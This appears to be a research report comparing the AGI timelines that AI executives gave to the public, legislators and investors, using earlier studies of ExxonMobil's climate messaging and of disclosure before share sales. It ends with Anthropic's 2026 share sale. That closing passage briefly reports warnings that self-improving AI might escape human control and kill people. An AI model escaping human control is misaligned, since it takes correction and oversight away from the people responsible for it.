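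The figure of 80% depends heavily on one coding decision. To avoid penalising doubts that were reasonable at the time, Supran and Oreskes ignored doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about the human contribution in documents up to 1995, the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, first reached each conclusion. Without this allowance, only 17% of the internal documents acknowledge human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 61% mix acknowledgement with doubt, and 22% express only doubt. The internal documents still differ from the advertorials, but less sharply. Fourteen of 18 internal documents acknowledged the problem at least in part, compared with five of 26 advertorials.

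The internal documents are also much older than the advertorials. All but two predate the IPCC's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. This gap strengthens the result, although it would normally ruin a matched comparison, because the evidence for human-caused warming grew over the period and an honest company should have become less doubtful. The same reasoning would help with AI, where experts now forecast earlier dates. An executive who gave investors an early date and then gave legislators a later one could less easily attribute the difference to new evidence.

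A more serious weakness is that the study treats Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed by merging in 1999 as one speaker. The early internal files it quotes are mainly Exxon's, while the advertorials from before the merger, including nine in 1997 that expressed doubt, were Mobil's. Part of the contrast is therefore between one company's files and another's advertising.

The objection does not apply after Exxon and Mobil merged. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial headed "Unsettled Science". The company's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored several chapters of the IPCC's 2001 report, which found stronger evidence that human activity had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

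ExxonMobil's defence, first made before the study appeared, was that it had researched climate change openly and never suppressed the results. It listed more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists and said that its accusers relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements". Selection is a fair worry with leaked files because they aren't a random sample. Supran and Oreskes tried to address this by including the publications the company had offered in its defence. *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (Mulvey, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reported the company's attack a day after the study was published.

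Supran and Oreskes agree with the company that its scientists' research reflected the state of climate science. They object to what the company told the public. The list of articles doesn't address that objection, because few readers of a newspaper advertisement will have read the journals too.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared every available projection of global warming in the records of Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Most were accurate, and as a group they were at least as skilful as projections from academic and government models. The scientists had also correctly predicted when human-caused warming would first become detectable. Supran said in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* that the company's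 data "contradicted its public statements", which had exaggerated the uncertainties. Any projections published in journals were never secret, which supports the company's claim to have researched climate change openly but doesn't explain why its advertisements stressed doubt.

An internal forecast could separate belief from messaging in AI, even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. The accuracy of Exxon's projections matters to the case against the company because it shows that the scientists weren't just guessing. But judging sincerity requires knowing whether the private forecast matched the public one at the time, and whether the executive who spoke in public had read the private forecast and agreed with it, since a company's researchers and its advertising department can hold different views without anyone having lied.

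Companies can sound more optimistic in private than in public, contrary to what a critic might guess. Marlene Fiol's 1995 study of forest-products companies, which Coleman considers the most significant earlier work of this kind, compared letters to shareholders with internal planning documents. The companies were more likely to describe changing circumstances as risks in the letters and as opportunities in the internal documents. Fiol scored general tone and did not match documents on the same issue, so the result may reflect the documents' different purposes. It is still a reason to predict the direction of a gap between public and private statements before measuring it.

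### What companies disclose before someone sells shares

Research on timing starts from the suspicion of what accountants call hyping. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* defines it as managers using disclosures before an offering to sell shares at an artificially high price. Hyping is hard to identify because an honest company also has reason to say more before it sells shares, since buyers want to know what they are buying.

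Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied publicly traded companies that sold additional shares. Starting six months before the sale, these companies sharply increased their disclosures, especially the kinds managers had the most discretion over. The increase remained after Lang and Lundholm accounted for the companies' current and future earnings, and it tended to be largest where existing shareholders were also selling.

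Lang and Lundholm used later share prices to judge whether the extra disclosure was information or hype. Prices should have held up if the disclosure informed investors and fallen if it was hype. Companies that had kept their disclosure steady saw their share prices rise before the offering and fall only slightly when they announced it. Prices also rose at companies that had greatly increased their disclosure, but then fell much further at the announcement and continued to do badly. Lang and Lundholm say only that the disclosure "may have been" hype. Their caution is justified because companies with unusually uncertain prospects might both disclose more and disappoint investors more often.

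The most useful finding for AI is that forward-looking statements did not become more frequent before the offerings. Securities law discouraged these statements, which include timeline claims. Someone who counted only AGI dates in the months before a public share sale might therefore find no increase and conclude that the company had not hyped its shares, when it had done so through product demonstrations, customer numbers and other news. The test needs to cover those as well.

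Companies not yet listed on the stock market behave somewhat similarly, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic spent years in that position. Dambra, Schonberger and Wasley (2024), in *Creating visibility*, found that private companies commonly issue press releases and appear at investor and industry conferences before they file a prospectus. They explain this by the benefits of visibility. Wanting investors to have heard of the company is a weaker motive than wanting to mislead them, but either could lead a chief executive to make more public appearances in the year before a listing. A rise in the number of timeline claims would therefore be little evidence of bias by itself, and a researcher would also need to check whether the predicted dates changed.

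Companies do issue more forecasts when insiders, rather than the company itself, are selling shares. In *The Dark Side of Investor Conferences*, Bushee, Taylor and Zhu (2023) examined the days around conferences at which managers present to investors and analysts. Their data covered more than 122,000 presentations by nearly 5,400 companies between 2008 and 2016, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Company Managers Use Investor Conferences to Hype Their Stocks*. In the ten days before a presentation, companies issued more forecasts, press releases and voluntary 8-Ks (notices of company news filed with the SEC), and afterwards they disclosed less. Senior managers and other insiders also sold more of their own shares just before the presentation.

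The strongest part of the study is the link between the news and the selling. *The Dark Side of Investor Conferences* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the researchers' summary, reports that disclosures before the conference raised the share price by 1% on average where insiders were selling and lowered it by 0.13% where they were not. Share prices then fell over the next six months at companies whose managers had both issued good news and sold shares. Insiders who sold before such a conference made trades averaging $1.3 million and avoided an average loss of about $208,000.

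An innocent motive, such as letting managers discuss news freely on stage, could explain the burst of announcements before a conference, but not the insiders' sales or the later fall in price. Bushee and his colleagues also considered whether the insiders needed cash or feared lawsuits, but someone with those motives would do better to sell after the conference, when the news was out. Because the results are averages over thousands of companies, they are good evidence that some managers hype their shares but are of little use for judging a particular executive, such as Altman or Amodei.

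*Save The Date* (Cabrera, Kolokolova and Zhang, 2025) extended the idea to more than 1,000 investor days held between 2011 and 2022. A company organises its own investor day, so it controls the date, the content and the guest list, much as an AI company controls a product launch. The researchers called an event hyped if, between its announcement and the event, the company filed at least one voluntary 8-K and insiders sold more shares than they bought. Prices rose more before hyped events than before the others, then fell back afterwards. Around the other events, prices also rose on the news from the day itself. The paper's example of high expectations is Tesla's investor day in March 2023, when the shares rose beforehand and fell 7% the next day.

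The company's control over the date is also the design's main weakness. Managers may schedule an investor day because they have good news, which would then explain both the timing and the optimism. Cabrera and colleagues compared each company with a similar one that held no investor day, but they could match companies only on recorded traits such as past results, not on what managers knew was coming. Funding rounds raise the same problem in AI. A laboratory that has just trained a much better model has reason both to raise money and to shorten its forecast, so early dates could cluster around a funding round even if its executives were sincere.

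Splitting events by whether insiders sold partly solves this problem. Good news should make executives optimistic whether or not they are selling. If AI executives predicted earlier dates before they or their employees sold shares than before comparable product launches, good news alone would be a less convincing explanation.

### A suspected bias in AI forecasts

People suspected AI forecasters of bias long before those forecasters had companies to promote. The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the latest date at which they could still be alive to benefit, an idea that became known as the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who reportedly plotted public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers. She reportedly found that the predicted dates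 matched the years in which the predictors would turn 70, but according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Their database held 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Twelve of these dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is barely more than the roughly 17% expected by chance if the dates were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it.

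AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, ran another test on an edited version of the data. If the law held, a 30-year-old would predict AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about 10. The AI Impacts (2015) analysis found almost no relationship between people's age and how far away they predicted AI to be. The correlation was −0.017, where −1 would match the law perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship. The law might still hold for mind uploading, which could save a person's life more directly than human-level AI would.

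This explanation had a plausible motive, a memorable name and a striking anecdote, but it mostly failed when someone counted the cases. The suspicion that executives time their AGI dates to suit funding rounds rests on the same kind of support. The earlier failure doesn't rule out bias among executives, though, because the tests concerned a wish to survive rather than a financial motive, and few of the people in the database ran companies whose value depended on AI timelines.

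There is slightly more evidence for a related suspicion. Critics joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, near enough to make the predictor's work seem important and too far off to embarrass the predictor. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead, and called this weak evidence for the pattern.

But the 62 were not all experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and the non-expert group. The mistake undermined the paper's claim that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.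 Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. He found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

How researchers turn a statement into a year also affects the result. When someone gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. AI Impacts recorded the first year in which the person had claimed AI was more likely than not. On nearly the same set of predictions, Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 and AI Impacts' gave 2037. That seven-year difference is tolerable in a study of forecasts that run to the end of the century, but many executives' timelines are shorter than seven years, so the choice of method could easily create or hide the shift a researcher is looking for.

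AI Impacts also made the closest thing to an audience test in this literature. It compared voluntary public statements about human-level AI with surveys of similar people, who answered more or less anonymously and so had little to gain from giving an exciting date. In three of seven comparisons, the survey median was later than the public statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts put the typical difference at around a decade, which is high given how mixed the results are.

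The surveys and the statements also came from different people. Those with surprising views may be more eager to publish them, which could explain the gap. Ruling this out would require comparing what the same people say in both settings.

### What AI researchers would have to do without

The most obvious shortage is in the number of executives. If companies were equally likely to lean either way, 13 or more of Coleman's 16 opponents would have leaned towards warning the EPA only about 1% of the time. With four AI executives, all four would lean the predicted way by chance about 6% of the time. Collecting hundreds of quotations from the same four people would show more about each of them but would not increase the number of executives in the sample.

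Oil companies also had to address the subject, because every public company must discuss the main risks to its business in its 10-K. Researchers could therefore learn something when a company left a risk out. OpenAI and Anthropic filed no 10-Ks while they were private. Alphabet files them, but no rule requires it to say when Google DeepMind expects AGI. AI executives choose where to talk about dates and can stay silent where a date would be awkward, so researchers can't interpret the gaps in the record.

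The researchers who studied ExxonMobil used an archive that reached back to the 1970s, much of which became public only after journalists obtained it in 2015. An equally full archive from an AI laboratory might not appear for decades. The researchers could also compare predictions with temperature, which both sides could measure, whereas AGI has no comparable measure.

The studies of timing relied largely on share prices, because a price that rises on an announcement and falls back later suggests that the announcement oversold the company. A private company has no daily share price. Its valuation changes when it raises money, perhaps months apart, and by then new models and revenue have changed what the company is worth. Alphabet has a daily price, but advertising and cloud computing also move it, so the effect of a remark by Hassabis about AGI would be hard to detect.

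## What have AI executives told the public, legislators, employees and investors?

In the statements that have become public, AI executives mostly gave different audiences the same dates, but varied how much they hedged, which milestone they named, or what they used the date to argue. Anthropic has the fullest record because its leaders have named dates to Congress, the White House, business leaders and the press, and one of its investor presentations leaked. But nearly all of these claims were made in public, and executives have the strongest motive to shift their dates in private.

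### The claims

The most reliable claims are those the speakers wrote down themselves or made in front of an official transcriber. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned a Senate subcommittee about the misuse of AI. Two years later, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and one of its co-founders, gave a House committee a date for powerful AI, Anthropic's preferred milestone, in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025). The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), also records his unscripted answers. Between the two testimonies, Anthropic (2025) sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and summarised them in a public announcement.

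Most of the other claims come from journalists, who choose which sentences to print, so it is less certain how the executives hedged them. For example, The Express Tribune (2025) and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* both quote Amodei at the 2025 World Economic Forum in Davos, but he sounds much surer in one than in the other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quoted Amodei, Altman and Hassabis in its own testimony to a House subcommittee. The 2023 investor presentation is known from extracts that TechCrunch published.

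The table lists the newest claims first. If a speaker gave only a time span, the date column shows the day of the claim plus that span.

| Claim made | Speaker | Audience | Milestone | Date named | Probability | Hedge or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later in 2026 | Hassabis | Public | AGI | 2028–29 | None | None reported | Kanchwala |
| July 2026 | Altman | Investing podcast | AGI | None ("very close") | None | None reported | 龙 |
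| January 2026 | Amodei | Davos | All the work of software developers | By January 2027 | None | None reported | Kahn |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Davos | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | By January 2028 | None | None reported | Kahn |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Davos | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2031–36 | 50% within the decade | May need one or two breakthroughs | Kahn |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Public and Meta's investors | Superintelligence | None ("in sight") | None | None reported | Gizmodo |
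| June 2025 | Clark | House committee | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Ranges from "could" to "arrives" | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | White House | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | None | "Could", "as soon as" | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | White House | Powerful AI | Before January 2029 | None | None | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Public | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | "We expect" | Anthropic |
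| January 2025 | Amodei | Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | About 2027 | None | "Plausible it could be longer" | The Express Tribune |
| January 2025 | Altman | Public | AGI | Before January 2029 | "Probably" | "I think" | Bloomberg |
| January 2025 | Altman | Donald Trump, by phone | AGI | Before January 2029 | None | None reported | The Japan Times |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Public | AGI | 2028–30 | "Probably" | "I think" | CSET |
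| Late 2024 | Musk | Public | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | None | None reported | Gizmodo |
| Late 2024 | Musk | Public | AI smarter than all people combined | 2030 | "100%" | None reported | Gizmodo |
| September 2024 | Altman | Public | Superintelligence | Early to mid-2030s | "Possible" | May take longer | Altman's essay |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Senate subcommittee | AI that can supply every missing step in a biological attack | 2025–26 | "Substantial risk" | If nobody adds safeguards | Amodei |
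| Early 2023 | Anthropic | Investors | AI that automates large parts of the economy | Around 2025–26 | None | "Could begin to" | TechCrunch |

Of the executives in the table, only Hassabis and Musk gave a numerical probability. Words like "could" and "probably" can mean a wide range of probabilities, so most of these claims are hard to test.

Musk gave the nearest date and the highest probability. His first deadline passed at the end of 2025, and a few weeks later Hassabis still called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. But the table lists Musk's claims to only one audience, so his entries are better evidence about his accuracy than about his sincerity.

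### Anthropic's filing and its announcement

In March 2025 Anthropic gave the White House and the public the same forecast at the same time, which allows an unusually close comparison between the two audiences. In its filing responding to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic defined the milestone by the same four properties in both documents, starting with intellectual ability that matches or exceeds a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines.

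"As soon as" describes the early edge of a range, whereas "we expect" describes the middle. The end of the range also moves, from some time in 2027 to early 2027. Read literally, the public claim was firmer and slightly nearer than the one made to the government. A company using its timeline strategically to win government help would be expected to do the reverse, and Anthropic was asking for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, tighter export controls on chips, and more government capacity to test AI models.

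The filing's introduction also contains an unhedged claim that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029. All three statements could come from one belief, for example a 60% chance by March 2027 and a 97% chance by January 2029. So the hedging changed much more than the date. The most likely reason is that someone shortened a long document for a web page.

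The announcement attributes the expectation to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, in which he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The company's summary therefore made him sound surer than he had been. Anthropic may have become more confident in the five months between the two, and it did cite its newest models as further evidence. Careless paraphrase could also have turned "could come as early as" into "we expect".

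The phrase "during this Administration" is almost the same as one Altman had used two months earlier. In a small but clear case of fitting the emphasis to the audience, both companies stated their forecast in terms of the listener's time in office. Neither had to change a belief to do so, because the term ends on a fixed date in January 2029. But an official is more likely to act on something that will happen while he is in office, which is a good reason to choose the phrase.

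### One witness, one hearing, five wordings

Clark's appearance before the House committee in June 2025 shows how much a claim can vary when the audience stays the same. The hearing lasted an hour and forty minutes. According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark described the timing of advanced AI in at least five ways:

- In his opening statement, which matches his written testimony, powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027".
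- Asked whether Congress should stop the states from regulating AI, he said extremely powerful systems would be built in "the coming 18 months or so", and that Anthropic expected "truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026.
- Asked about the states again, he said "single-digit years".
- Asked whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use, he said "several years", and thought Congress should be ready to discuss the effects on society in "3 or 4 years or so".
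- Asked when safety tests needed to be ready, he summed up his own timeline as "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

A suspicious reader could find a pattern in this. Clark was most definite when he was asking for a federal framework and tests within a year. He was vaguest when a congresswoman, who had just mentioned a tax on AI companies' revenue, asked whether those companies should pay more.

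The pattern is weaker than it looks. "Single-digit years" is one of his vaguest phrases, and he used it while stressing how little time Congress had. The "3 or 4 years" referred to a future discussion of what powerful AI was doing to society, which would come after powerful AI arrived. He was also answering unscripted questions from a dozen politicians, so he probably phrased some things loosely.

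The hearing is more useful as a measure of ordinary variation. Within one morning, with no change of audience or evidence, Clark went from "could be buildable" to "arrives", and from 18 months to a phrase that covers anything up to nine years. A researcher who compared one of these answers with a remark to investors could easily have mistaken the difference for an audience effect. A difference between audiences is evidence of such an effect only if it is larger than the differences a speaker produces in front of a single audience. The gap between Anthropic's filing and its announcement is smaller than the gaps within Clark's testimony, so it is poor evidence of an audience effect.

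Clark also gave the committee essentially the same date that Anthropic had given the White House and the public in March. All three audiences heard "late 2026 or early 2027", or something very close to it, within four months. But Anthropic wanted both branches of government to act, so a near date served its interests in every case. The consistency fits sincere belief as well as a company with one message and no reason to vary it.

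### What investors and senators heard in 2023

The one comparison that includes a private pitch shows a much larger difference, though not in the date. In early 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise up to $5 billion. In its pitch deck, it told investors that its planned models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

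That July, Amodei told the Senate subcommittee that he expected "medium-term" risks in two to three years, meaning 2025 or 2026. He based this on growth in computing power, saying that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates give a six- to twentyfold increase a year. He thought that if the trend continued, AI could supply the bioweapon-making steps that attackers cannot find in textbooks or online. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his spoken version, which gives the same timeframe and also uses the phrase "substantial risk".

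Investors and senators therefore heard predictions about the same two years, but investors heard that AI would start to automate the economy and senators heard that it might help to kill people. The dates match exactly and the milestones barely overlap, so whether the claims look consistent depends on which of the two someone records.

Both forecasts can follow from one belief. A model that is good enough at science to help a weapon-maker is probably good enough to do a lot of paid work, and Amodei did tell the senators that AI could speed up cancer treatment and make energy cheaper within a few years. It is more telling that his written testimony left out so much about jobs. He mentioned employment in a single sentence, to say that AI's effects on it did not fit neatly into any of his time periods. Anthropic had been more specific with investors a few months earlier, when it was raising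 money on the prospect of automating large parts of the economy. Senators who worry about jobs would presumably have wanted to know that.

Coleman found this kind of difference in the oil industry, where companies relied on omission and emphasis and avoided outright contradiction. However, this comparison covers only one pair of documents. Amodei led the company but may not have written the deck, the public has seen only extracts from it, and witnesses at a hearing about regulation can be expected to talk about danger.

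Anthropic's policy requests also changed more than its timelines did. In 2023 Amodei wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development". In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. When a congressman asked Clark in June whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses, Clark replied that it was too early to say, although he expected powerful AI within about 18 months.

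There are fair explanations for the change. The science of testing was immature, as Amodei himself had said in 2023, and a new administration was less interested in regulation. But a near date makes a request urgent whether a company is asking a government that favours regulation for mandatory tests or asking one that doesn't for power stations. To see whether Anthropic ever gives a later date, a researcher would need a hearing where the company was resisting a rule.

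### How far Amodei's dates have drifted

In January 2025, Amodei gave the same forecast with different levels of confidence. Gizmodo quotes him at Davos predicting, without qualification, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The Express Tribune quotes him at the same meeting saying "I don't know if it'll be 2027", and that it might take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". CSET gave the House subcommittee a third version, from an essay on export controls he published that month. Its confidence falls between the other two, with 2026–27 as the "most likely" time.

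CSET's testimony also shows that claims made to one audience can reach another. The executives hadn't been speaking to that subcommittee, but CSET's witness, who had no company to promote, quoted their dates to its members. An executive who wanted to give legislators a later date than he gave everyone else would have to deny what he had been quoted as saying.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted "Nobel-level" research in "multiple fields" within two years, which is close to his earlier timetable. In March 2025 his company had expected Nobel-level ability in most disciplines by late 2026 or 2027. The new deadline of January 2028 was later by about a year at most, and the milestone was slightly easier because it covered multiple fields instead of most.

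His horizon has also shortened, from two to three years in 2023 to one to two years in 2026. Critics who say that AGI is always a few years away would expect it to stay the same. If he had kept to his original date, it would have run out by the summer of 2026. His forecasts seem to fall between these two patterns, but the comparison is inexact because the 2023 milestone was dangerous scientific skill and the later ones are broader.

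*Predictions*, an undated summary of executives' statements by Frontier Voices, contains the closest thing to a full forecast from Amodei. It reports that he is 90% confident of human-level AI within ten years and has a "hunch" that it could take one to two. People who heard only the ten-year estimate would have quite a different idea of how soon to act from people who heard only the hunch.

### Altman and Zuckerberg

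Altman's public claims are more consistent than his reputation suggests. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible within "a few thousand days". If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, it would arrive between early 2030 and late 2035. In January 2025, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. AGI is the easier milestone, so it should come first. In an essay that month about knowing how to build AGI, he gave no date.

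By January 2026, according to Kahn, Altman was saying that AI had already begun to move past AGI towards superintelligence. In July he said AGI was very close. These statements are difficult to reconcile, and the obvious explanation is that he was using different definitions of AGI, a term he has called "sloppy". His view of the technology may well have stayed the same throughout. But a speaker who can place AGI in the past or the future by changing its definition has little need to change a predicted date.

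On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told both the public and shareholders that superintelligence was "in sight". He used the phrase in an open letter and on Meta's quarterly earnings call, where executives present results and answer analysts' questions.

The match between the letter and the call is little evidence of his sincerity. Analysts would have read the letter and journalists were listening to the call, so someone would have noticed any difference within hours. He also gave no date that could shift between audiences. "In sight" implies that something is close, but it can't be shown to be late. The cheap-talk model predicts this sort of broad claim from a speaker with a large stake.

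### Hassabis as a comparison

Altman and Amodei have repeatedly had to persuade outside investors. Hassabis is the best available comparison because Alphabet funds Google DeepMind from its other businesses. If fundraising leads executives to give earlier dates, Hassabis should give later ones, and at Davos in 2026 he did.

Over a longer period, the contrast is less clear. In the autumn of 2024 Hassabis was saying that AGI might be ten years away (the mid-2030s). By January 2025 he was saying "probably three to five years" (2028–30), in the quotation that CSET used. A year later he said five to ten (2031–36), and later in 2026 two to three (2028–29). A change in definition doesn't explain this, at least between January 2025 and January 2026. In Axios in early 2025, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and he used nearly the same words at Davos in 2026.

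That is a bigger swing than anything in Amodei's record, and it comes from the executive with the least need to raise money. If Altman had said ten years, then four, then eight, then three, many people would have looked for a funding round to match each change. Loose wording may explain some of the swing. Kahn reports that Hassabis also gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade", which would mean he had hardly changed his mind since the previous January if he meant by 2030, but had become much more cautious if he meant within ten years. Either way, an executive's dates can change by several years without pressure to raise money, so a shift of that size in another executive's dates is not evidence of messaging on its own.

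In the winter of 2024–25, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all became more confident within a few months of each other. During that period, models trained to reason step by step began to match experts on difficult science questions. New evidence would affect all three men, whereas OpenAI's need for money would not obviously affect Hassabis. The leaders may also have influenced each other, since none would want to appear to expect his laboratory to finish last.

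Hassabis also has non-financial reasons for giving longer timelines. His definition of AGI is stricter. Frontier Voices describes his proposed test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He also thinks today's methods lack something, and at Davos he listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Someone who believes research breakthroughs are still needed should give a later and wider range than someone who believes more computing power will be enough.

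He also has commercial motives. He competes for researchers with the same companies, and presumably for money and chips with the rest of Alphabet. Alphabet faces regulators in many countries and might prefer to sound measured, so his longer timeline could be partly messaging too.

Yann LeCun is a counterexample to the idea that fundraising always produces short timelines. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI. He told an audience at Davos that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, would never reach human-level intelligence. A founder with a rival technology would want investors to believe this, but LeCun had argued it for years before he had a company to fund. The need to raise money can favour one founder saying that human-level AI is near and another saying that current methods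 won't reach it, and both may be sincere.

### The executives beside the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, economists, AI researchers and people in industry who forecast AI progress. It chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Gizmodo reports that the panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario by about 2030. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

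The executives sound more optimistic than the experts, but how far the two groups disagree depends on how the executives hedge their claims. Someone who says that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" 2027 might put the chance of that at 23% or less, but someone who calls 2026–27 the "most likely" time, or says that powerful AI "will be built" before 2029, cannot put it that low. The average panellist might accept one sentence in Anthropic's filing but would reject another a page earlier.

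The milestones also differ. Anthropic defines powerful AI by what it would be able to do, while the panel's scenario requires some of those things to have been done. A system could be able to design a cancer drug years before anyone tested the drug on patients. One panellist wrote that "radical change in major systems" takes longer than four or five years, and another expected bottlenecks wherever AI remained weak. An executive could agree with both and still expect powerful AI by 2027.

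A gap of a few years between the executives and the panel's experts could reflect caution among the experts as easily as salesmanship among the executives, because experts have underestimated AI progress before. In a 2022 study by the same institute, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2030. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025.

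The panel is still a useful guide to what informed people with less at stake believe. Short timelines are a minority view among them, but not a fringe one. They give such rapid progress nearly a one-in-four chance, so some of them presumably think it likely, and an executive who says the same may be sincere.

### The empty cells

The largest gap in the table is private pitches to investors. It has only one, from 2023, which is known only because it leaked. The table has nothing comparable for OpenAI or xAI. The parts of later investor material that leaked to the press have tended to be about money. Fortune reports that Anthropic's projections for investors showed it breaking even in 2028, two years ahead of OpenAI. An executive could present that projection whether he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2028 or only a better chatbot.

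Leaked pitch decks are also a poor sample of what executives tell investors, because journalists print the most striking lines. A deck that promised steady growth and named no date would probably not make the news, so even from a few more leaks we would learn more about the boldest pitches than about the usual ones. Anthropic's prospectus for its 2026 share sale is no substitute, because putting a date in a prospectus is legally risky.

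The table contains no dated claim by Amodei, Altman, Hassabis or Musk to their own employees. Companies rarely publish internal messages, although court cases have begun to make some of them public.

The table covers Anthropic's claims to legislators well but hardly covers anyone else's. Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 and May 2025, but the table's only comparison between his public claims and what he told the government rests on anonymous accounts of a phone call. Hassabis and Musk have no entry for legislators. Most of the evidence about audiences in the matched comparisons therefore comes from Anthropic, which wanted the government to act in every case. The table has no claims from an executive trying to reassure a legislator who was ready to regulate, and such claims could show a date moving later.

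## What did Anthropic's 2026 share sale reveal?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's leaders described their technology to television viewers, to invited investors, to the markets regulator and to the general public, all within about ten weeks. In his best-known prediction from the sale, Amodei said several major diseases would disappear in under a decade, the same timeline he had already given in public. The amount he and the company said about danger varied far more.

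| Date in 2026 | Event | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic sends a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC | The regulator |
| 12–13 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slowdown, then appears on television | The general public |
| 28 September | Reuters reports what the draft prospectus contains | Investors and the public |
| 14 October | Anthropic holds an investor day in San Francisco | Invited investors |
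| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Anyone considering the shares |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the prospectus | Anyone considering the shares |
| About 10 November | Anthropic releases its roadshow video | Anyone considering the shares |
| 19 November | Trading begins | |

Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential draft in a short notice that gave no price or number of shares. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a company must publish its prospectus and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, and Anthropic's video appeared about 15 days after its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that existing shareholders were selling alongside the company. Lang and Lundholm found that companies tended to increase disclosure most before such sales.

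The September statements began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI behave as intended, publicly agreed with him. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay, warning that self-improving AI might escape human control. The next day, he told viewers of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "we need to slow down."

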